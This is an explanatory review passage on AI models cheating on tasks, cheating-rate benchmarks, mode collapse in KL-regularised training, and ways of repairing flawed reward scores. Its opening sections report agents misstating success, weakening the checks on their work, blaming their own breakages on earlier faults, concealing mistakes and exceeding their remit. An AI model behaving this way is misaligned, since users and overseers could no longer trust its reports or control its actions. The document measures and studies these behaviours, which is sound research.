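All of this is one user's experience, and Anthropic has since replaced both models. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI laboratory accepted most of the description but thought Greenblatt's way of working brought out the problems. Greenblatt ran models on very hard tasks with little supervision and relied heavily on their criticism of their own work. He had made the same point and expected far fewer problems in closely supervised programming. Another commenter, however, reported similar problems in Anthropic's standard coding tool. Several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then attributed the failure to an earlier fault without checking.

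The laboratory employee also saw no sign of deliberate deceit, and said the models follow simple habits that earned rewards in training and generally admit their mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, and had written that the behaviour did not look like intentional sabotage. He was less sure about attempts to cover up mistakes, which Anthropic had reported in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

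Later evidence on this point is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This does not directly contradict Greenblatt, because a model can report what it did without calling it wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its remit and tried to conceal something. METR went looking for such cases, so the list cannot show how common they are.

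Limited ability might account for some of the failures. Greenblatt admitted that he often could not tell whether a model had followed a bad incentive or didn't know how to do the work. One commenter thought limited ability could be the more dangerous cause. A model might try hard and still produce a wrong solution that looks right to people and passes the model's own review. An evaluator who cannot see the fault will reward the solution whether it came from a bad incentive or limited ability.

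Another commenter had heard from a company that supplies training tasks to Anthropic about new rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. When Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the post, the same commenter found it less likely to do only part of the work. This is an anecdote, but it fits the idea that grading at least contributed to the problem.

### What a cheating rate measures

Several groups have since measured how often newer models cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results across 25 scenarios:

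| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even low rates of cheating matter for an agent in constant use. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, a model with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and a model with a rate of 4.1 per cent would have a 98 per cent chance.

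The rates also depend on the test. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. That was nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, but still the lowest on the benchmark. The next lowest, Muse Spark 1.3, was at 39 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Rankings within one test are therefore more informative than a single percentage.

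The wider set of findings that Rogero collected for MIRI varies even more. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. The software company Cursor had another model audit Opus 4.8's work on a different benchmark, and that model judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts.

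Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating. In a 2025 METR test, the cheating rate was 80 per cent both with the original instructions and with an added plea not to cheat. It was 95 per cent when the testers instead asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating.

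Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain part of the conflict. On a fixed set of tasks, a better model can more often succeed honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. But people give better models harder work, and Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated again on harder versions. Better models may also produce more convincing fakes.

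For open-ended work, the main limitation is that testers can count only the cheating they recognise. The AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The institute counts an action as cheating if a model breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the scope of the task. A model that quietly drops the weakest analysis from a research report might do neither. Greenblatt warned that companies improve their models on the measures they have, so a falling rate may partly reflect progress on the kinds of cheating that are easiest to measure. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit his forecast that visible problems would shrink, but they do not test his expectation about work that experts struggle to judge.

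A model that never cheats can still write a dull story or give a patient mistaken advice. Quality can also improve while cheating continues. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, the share of projects that the best models completed acceptably rose from 2.5 per cent to about 20 per cent within a year. Mazeika's team first noticed models faking parts of their work on these same projects. Any fake that fooled the people judging the projects would have counted as a success.

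## How training on a score narrows the range of answers

A policy that never exploits flaws in its reward can still give nearly the same answer every time. When asked for a metaphor about time, language models mostly compare it to a river. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It does little harm when a patient needs one clear warning, but a novelist looking for ideas needs alternatives, and on a contested question a single repeated answer leaves out what many people think. Some of this narrowing follows from the mathematics of the reward, so it would happen even if training worked perfectly.

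### How a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in probability

Because the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), the odds between any two answers become:

final odds = starting odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two stories, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, the same tiny lead that agreement had in the sycophancy example. With a β of 0.02, the odds of writing the higher-scoring story grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, so the best policy writes it 99.3 per cent of the time.

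Training amplifies differences in taste in the same way. If 60 per cent of readers prefer a brief reply and 40 per cent a detailed one, a reward model that records this split correctly scores the brief reply ln 1.5 higher. With a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the final odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1 in favour of the brief reply. The policy then writes the detailed reply only about 2 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of readers prefer it.

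Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general rule for two answers. Each one's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If both answers start out equally likely, the policy gives the more popular one this often:

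| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Setting β to 1 would reproduce people's preferences exactly, but it would also keep the policy close to the starting model in every other way, including its faults. Real training runs usually stop before they reach the best policy, so these figures show the direction of training but not where it ends.

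### Why rare good answers stay rare

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same, whatever β is. Suppose the starting model gives a common metaphor 49.5 per cent of the time, an equally good but unusual one 0.5 per cent, and poor ones the other 50 per cent. If training removes the poor ones, the model will give the common metaphor 99 per cent of the time and the unusual one 1 per cent. To become equally likely, the unusual metaphor would need an extra reward of β × ln 99, which is 0.09 if β is 0.02 and 0.46 if β is 0.1. More accurate scoring would not help, because the scores are already right. Equal rewards are common with mechanical checks, which give every correct answer the same mark.

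*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the KL penalty is weak or correct answers all earn the same reward, both directions of the penalty tend to define a best policy that concentrates on few answers. The usual direction, reverse KL, averages over answers drawn from the trained policy. Forward KL averages over answers from the starting model, so it heavily penalizes dropping any answer that model gives. Many researchers blamed the direction of the penalty for the loss of variety, and the paper describes a common belief that forward KL preserves it. In the example of the two stories, forward KL would still favour one story, giving 91 and 9 per cent instead of 99.3 and 0.7. Equally rewarded answers would again keep their starting odds. The paper proposes a method, MARA, that changes the target so that the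 best policy spreads over several good answers.

Without a KL penalty, which some recent recipes omit, even equally good answers can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that picks one of several outcomes. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average reward, then:

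rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Suppose the policy gives answer A 30 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, both with a reward of 1, and answer C, with a reward of 0, the other 50 per cent. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. The push towards each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. A's probability rises faster because the policy gives A more often and so reinforces it more often. As the gap between them widens, the push towards A grows relative to the push towards B.

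Sinha and colleagues showed this on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Early in GRPO training, attempts reached both end points, but by the end nearly all of them went to the one with 35 routes. Something similar may happen in text if a model can phrase one idea in many ways and another in only a few.

Their claim that collapse is inevitable, even with a KL penalty, is too strong. The best policy under the penalized objective keeps equally good answers at their starting odds relative to each other. The drift also slows as C disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero. The analysis applies best to long training runs without a penalty.

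### Raters who prefer the familiar

Equally good answers do not always get equal rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They connect it to findings in cognitive psychology and report it in real preference datasets. Answers that the starting model gives often are likely to be familiar, so this bias rewards answers for already being common.

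Suppose the starting model gives a familiar metaphor 60 per cent of the time and an equally good but less familiar one 40 per cent of the time, and 51 per cent of raters choose the familiar one. The best policy gives the familiar metaphor 69 per cent of the time with a β of 0.1, and 92 per cent of the time with a β of 0.02.

Automatic scorers may also give equally good answers different scores for arbitrary reasons. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, then compared the average ratings with the scores from six leading reward models and four judges. The scores agreed less well with people when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since any scorer's correlation with people falls when the real differences are small. The drop still matters for training, because when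 the KL penalty is weak, an arbitrary gap of 0.1 between two scores can lead the model to give the higher-scoring answer almost every time.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues also ran the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are. From about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, they chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

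For the 25 models described in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Switching models added little variety, since answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

These figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to different requests, partly because answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format. They would be fairly similar even if their ideas differed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models to allow for this. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded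 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. So the answers do repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is much less remarkable than the comparison with different requests suggests.

Jiang and colleagues plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the metaphors in the original models' answers, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. The remaining metaphors used many rarer images. In 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it exaggerates how similar answers are in general.

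Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

A model can still produce the rarer ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of dimensions over which the answers' embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Among answers whose main idea a language model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the most effective rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were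 any good.

Narrowing is most obvious when the task itself calls for variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly at random from several options picked the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. In some cases, the favoured option was more than a million times as likely as another. Developers can flatten a model's probabilities by raising a setting called the temperature, but even at a temperature of 2, those odds would still be over 1,000 to 1. As the paper's title implies, the models could describe the right probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses this ability. It asks a model to write out several answers with a probability for each, and it requires no further training.

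### Which stage of training removes the variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied when models lose variety in their answers, which comparing finished models cannot show. They tracked variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, programs and questions about values. Their main measure was the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

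Olmo 3's Think models learned to reason at length by imitating about 2.3 million examples from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its Instruct models answer directly and learned from a broader set of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their final stage was reinforcement learning with mechanical checks and no KL penalty. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

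| | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of original variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from imitation, before either line was trained on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in the Think line to its narrow set of teachers. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model and recovered a median of 40 per cent of the variety that model had lost, which supports their explanation. But the two lines differ in more than the number of teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The teachers had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and Olmo may have inherited some of their narrowness.

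Training on a score can still greatly reduce variety on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the original variety from the Instruct model's answers. The type of reward also mattered. RL-Zero models trained to follow instructions about format kept 99 per cent of their variety on average, and those trained on code that had to pass tests kept 88 per cent. Because all these rewards came from mechanical checks, the study does not show how much variety a learned reward for essays or stories would remove.

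Varied wording can hide a narrower range of answers. On story prompts, the Think model used a much wider range of words and phrases than the pretrained model, but the average distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Readers could therefore get the same plot many times in different words.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by up to 32 per cent on some tasks, but variety barely changed on most. This suggests that reasoning before answering does not cause the lack of variety. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that developers cannot fix the problem without changing training, but the reworded requests that Schaeffer and colleagues tried changed the answers without any training.

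### Losing the other side of an argument

A narrow default would matter less if users could always get a different answer by asking for one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model on one point of view also makes it worse at giving the opposite one on request.

Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable choices, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to imitate the choices on each side of six values. They held back all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

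The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every held-back question. As training continued, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. Training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with a reward model had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made these effects worse. The narrowing came later when the models wrote answers in their own words. Some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from a list, but further training weakened that ability too.

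The models mostly seemed unable to tell which choice matched the requested view, rather than unwilling to give it. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 almost never matched both choices to the right views or followed instructions for both sides. Dierking and colleagues then trained it briefly on questions that asked only which choice expressed a given view. Its success rates at recognising views and following instructions both rose above 90 per cent, while its default stayed mostly the same. These questions resembled the instruction-following test, which may explain some of the recovery, but its speed still suggests that the earlier training had not erased the ability.

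This experiment shows that measuring only a model's default answers can miss a second kind of loss. It does not show how well a commercial chatbot can represent opposing views, because companies train their models on many goals at once, whereas this experiment deliberately trained in one direction.

### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all 16 answers with the variety among the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. The share of the loss that remained among correct answers was less than 10 per cent on HumanEval (a programming test), 38 per cent on another programming test, 57 to 64 per cent on maths, and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. The low figure for HumanEval depends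 on how variety is measured, since correct programs from the Think model still had rather similar structures.

Nobody can split the loss this way for stories, because no check separates right from wrong. The pretrained model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones, while those from the trained Think and Instruct models were equivalent to about 2.6. But a language-model judge chose the trained models' stories in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. These models are probably the better choice for someone who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants 16 ideas. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety on this task, but their stories did no better with the judge than the pretrained model's.

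Exaggerating a majority preference can also improve answers. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of the comparisons in one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this was probably random error. If 60 per cent of raters pick the better answer and the rest pick the worse one by mistake, a policy that gives the better answer 98 per cent of the time corrects their mistakes. But if the other 40 per cent wanted something different, the same policy would be poor. The reward model cannot distinguish the two cases because it is trained only on the votes.

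A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety with the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by the chance that two human answers do. The ratio is 1 when variety is right, above 1 when the model repeats itself too much and below 1 when it is too varied. In the earlier example, two readers chosen at random want the same kind of reply with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Two replies from the trained policy match with probability 0.97, so its collision ratio is about 1.9.

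Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. On three large social surveys, three of the four had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning they repeated themselves far more than people did. On programming problems, where partial similarity between programs counted as a partial match, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Further imitation training on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

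They also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore vary its answers nearly as much as people do. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that imitating two teachers narrows a model, because a model that closely imitates a narrow source becomes narrow too. The remedy needs many human answers to the relevant kind of prompt, and it reproduces the variety in people's answers, including their mistakes. It also gives developers no way to train for answers better than the human ones.

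### Training methods that keep variety

Slocum and colleagues change the KL penalty. It combines two quantities: cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the starting model, and entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. KL divergence is the first minus the second, so a standard penalty gives them equal weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, weights them separately:

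objective = reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best policy then has these odds:

final odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × exp(difference in reward / α)

With β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the split between brief and detailed replies from 98–2 to 88–12. It also makes rare good answers more likely. Equally rewarded metaphors that started at 99 to 1, for example, end up at about 10 to 1. But other rare answers become more likely too. If α is 1, an answer that was a thousand times less likely than another with the same reward becomes half as likely as the other. Any nonsense that the reward model fails to mark down therefore becomes much more common.

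In tests on small Mistral models, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. At a temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories contained many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning reached similar variety with much less loss of quality, though quality still fell as variety rose. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium maths problems, where variety mostly means trying worse methods. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10 per cent better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts.

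Dierking and colleagues let developers choose the mix of viewpoints. A developer might specify that answers to contested questions should favour each side half the time. A judge estimates each answer's position, and training penalises the policy when the overall mix departs from the target. In theory, this changes how often each view appears without changing which answers the policy is most likely to give within a view. In two early tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the mix moved closer to its target while training still increased the reward on a different value. Somebody has to choose the target, and an even split would be wrong for a question with a known answer.

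Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling instead divides an answer's reward by the fraction of attempts in its group that give that answer. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give answer A and 4 give answer B, and both are correct. Ordinary GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero because all the rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal. With the scaling, A's reward becomes 1/0.75, or 1.33, and B's becomes 1/0.25, or 4. The advantages are then −0.58 for A and 1.73 for B, so training favours the rarer correct answer until the two are equally common.

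They tested the method on problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions, measuring the share that the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes that fit a set of experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional shapes that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit a set of observations | 10% | 61% |

In a separate test on designing drug molecules, it found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared to 418.

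In theory, the method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which could be a problem in open-ended work. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have 0.1 each, the policy would give the best answer only 9 per cent of the time. The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If all 16 stories in a group are different, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves GRPO's update unchanged. To use the method for stories, a developer would first have to sort them by idea, which would give the policy something else to exploit.

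*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method designed for open-ended prompts. It adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the instructions and trains one model to answer differently in each of six roles. The reward combines a reward model's score with a bonus for being unlike the most similar answer from the other roles. To keep the model from earning the bonus with strange or irrelevant text, MoDA gives it only to answers above a quality threshold. The threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the starting model, plus a fraction of the difference between their best and average scores. If the five scored 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the fraction were a half, the threshold would be 5. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

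The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. It gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. On open-ended requests held back from training, the average distance between its answers rose by 265 per cent. Its average score on seven general benchmarks also rose, by 10.3 percentage points, so the added variety did not visibly reduce performance there. But those benchmarks mostly have checkable answers and are weak evidence about the quality of stories or advice. The training bonus and the main measure of variety both rely on distances between embeddings, which may make the gain in variety look larger than it would seem to readers.

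Without a role in its instructions, the model goes back to its standard behaviour. This protects factual answers, but a user who asks once for a metaphor may still get the river metaphor. An application could assign each user a role at random, or generate all six answers and let the user choose, which would take about six times as much computation as generating one.

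## Repairing the score during training

A flawed score tends to do the most harm late in training, when the policy writes answers unlike those developers had in mind when they designed the score. Developers can correct the score during training or make its flaws harder to exploit. The repairs researchers have tested reduce the harm, but most need something scarce, such as expert time or a reliable way to check facts.

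### Refreshing the scorer with expert feedback

Ye and Benton tested how well a cheap scorer can stand in for an expert who occasionally corrects it. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for a research proposal on AI alignment. Stronger Claude models played the expert, and the scorer was a model about as strong as the one being trained.

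To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, and they counted these gains as 100 per cent. They chose by hand when to stop, because further training made the answers too alike. When they instead trained against the uncorrected proxy and stopped once the expert's scores began to fall, they recovered only 8 per cent of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39 per cent for plans (about 7 points).

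The repair is a loop:

1. Train the policy against the proxy for a while.
2. Have the expert write critiques of the policy's latest answers and score them.
3. Update the proxy with this feedback and resume training.

Ye and Benton updated the proxy in two ways. In the first, they changed only its grading prompt. The expert graded 100 answers every 50 steps, and they paused training for an update when the grades had clearly fallen. In the second, they fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. This proxy was harder to exploit, so they updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead.

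| Proxy | Stories: share of the gain recovered | Research plans: share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Revised prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Direct training needs roughly 100,000 grades, so ten times fewer is still about 10,000. Producing that many at the pace of Si and colleagues' reviewers would take more than four years of full-time work. A 1,000-word plan should be quicker to review than the finished projects those reviewers read, but the expert also has to write a critique.

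The recency of the answers that receive feedback matters, as well as the amount of feedback. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with proxies from different rounds of the loop. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which was fine-tuned only on critiques of the starting model's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting model's, but the later ones stayed closer to the expert after several hundred steps of training.

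Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model, and human experts may be less consistent and harder for a proxy to imitate.

### Why revised prompts and bare scores did less

A prompt has room for only a few of the expert's gradings. Ye and Benton's prompts contained five worked examples, or a rubric based on about ten, whereas fine-tuning used thousands. The first revision of the story rubric helped, but later ones added little. By then the proxy gave most new stories nearly full marks, so its scores barely distinguished good stories from bad. For research plans, the revised prompts did no better than the original one. Even after an update, the prompted proxies generally agreed with the expert less than they had before training began. Ye and Benton think that a proxy becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a policy has trained against it.

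They also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many graded stories as the fine-tuned version that recovered the full gain. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but within 200 steps the policy was again gaining reward while the expert's grades fell. A proxy trained on the written feedback without the scores recovered about 80 per cent of the gain, the same as one trained on an equal number of critiques with scores.

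One likely reason is that a score of 62 does not show whether the expert disliked a story's clichés or its incoherent ending. A proxy can fit such scores using features that happen to accompany good stories, and those features may become unreliable as the policy changes. However, the proxy trained on critiques also writes out its reasoning before it grades, while the score-only proxy outputs a number directly. Ye and Benton did not separate the effect of this reasoning from the effect of the feedback's content. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning before a verdict did not make judges more useful for training on stories, which suggests that the content matters more.

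Ye and Benton measured how well the proxy agreed with the expert by correlating the advantages each would give to answers in the same group. If the expert scores four stories 70, 72, 74 and 76, and the proxy swaps the middle two scores, the correlation is 0.8. In theory, a small training step against a proxy with any positive correlation should raise the expert's average score, but their estimates usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's grades were falling. A good correlation helps in choosing between similar proxies, but developers still need to check the policy's answers with the expert.

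### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout needs no extra feedback. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from each prompt's rubric and rewards the policy on the rest. It scores every answer in a group on the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. The change requires one line of code and no extra calls to the judge.

Yang and colleagues tested it on medical and science prompts with Qwen3 models of three sizes. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of prompts. In ordinary training on medical prompts, the largest model's score from the stronger judge fell after about step 240, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 by step 600. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a fixed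 amount, the two judges' scores would rise and fall together.

Randomly removing criteria is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from raising the score at every step. Suppose two answers each lead their groups by 6 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 3 points. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.2. The training signal for the shortcut is therefore noisier, though no smaller on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

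Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the earlier example of the dizzy patient, the long reply with dangerous advice about missed doses beat the short, correct one because it met two minor criteria that the short one missed. If dropout removes two of the five criteria at random, the long reply still wins nine times in ten, and the replies tie only when dropout removes those two minor criteria.

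The following scores come from the stronger judge. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600. The dropout runs removed about half the criteria at each step.

| Model and subject | Ordinary training: peak | Ordinary training: late | Dropout: peak | Dropout: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
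| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Dropout raised scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Removing 30 per cent of the criteria sometimes worked better than removing half. Removing 60 per cent worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

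The 3-point gain in medicine is doubtful because Yang and colleagues' second run with the same setting scored 23.1, no better than ordinary training. The 7-point gain in science is larger than this variation but comes from a single run. Dropout also left much of the undeserved credit in place. At step 600, the largest medical model trained with dropout received credit that the stronger judge rejected on 38 per cent of criteria, compared with 42 per cent without dropout.

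Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medium-sized medical model, where the comparison used the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger one beat both block dropout runs.

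### Stopping early instead

Because dropout barely changed the peak score, a developer who can stop training at the peak has little need for it. For every model and subject that Yang and colleagues tested, ordinary training scored higher at its peak than dropout did late in training. In science, the largest model scored 67.5 at the peak of ordinary training and 57.4 late in training with dropout. Each peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements and so is somewhat inflated, but noise can't account for a gap of 10 points.

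Stopping at the peak requires a signal that training has gone too far. Here the stronger judge provided that signal, but it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The self-internalization gap might provide one more cheaply. Even with a good signal, a policy trained on many kinds of task may peak at a different time on each, so no single stopping point would suit them all. Dropout is then an inexpensive way to limit the harm from stopping too late. Its advantage in the largest models lasted through two passes over the training data, so it did more than postpone the decline by a few hundred steps.

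Stopping early also gives up any improvement a better score would have allowed. Ye and Benton stopped their uncorrected story run near its best point but recovered only 8 per cent of the achievable gain, while updating the proxy recovered most of the rest. Neither early stopping nor dropout adds information about what a good answer contains.

### Mechanical checks inside a rubric

Some criteria in an open-ended task have definite answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by researchers at Huawei, uses a program to check these and a judge for the rest. Suppose a model answers a question about a photographed timetable, and one criterion is that it gives the last departure as 22:45. A language model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with 22:45. The extracting model isn't given the photograph or the correct time, so it can't fill in a time that the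 answer leaves out. About 61 per cent of the criteria in the data used to train the judge could be checked this way.

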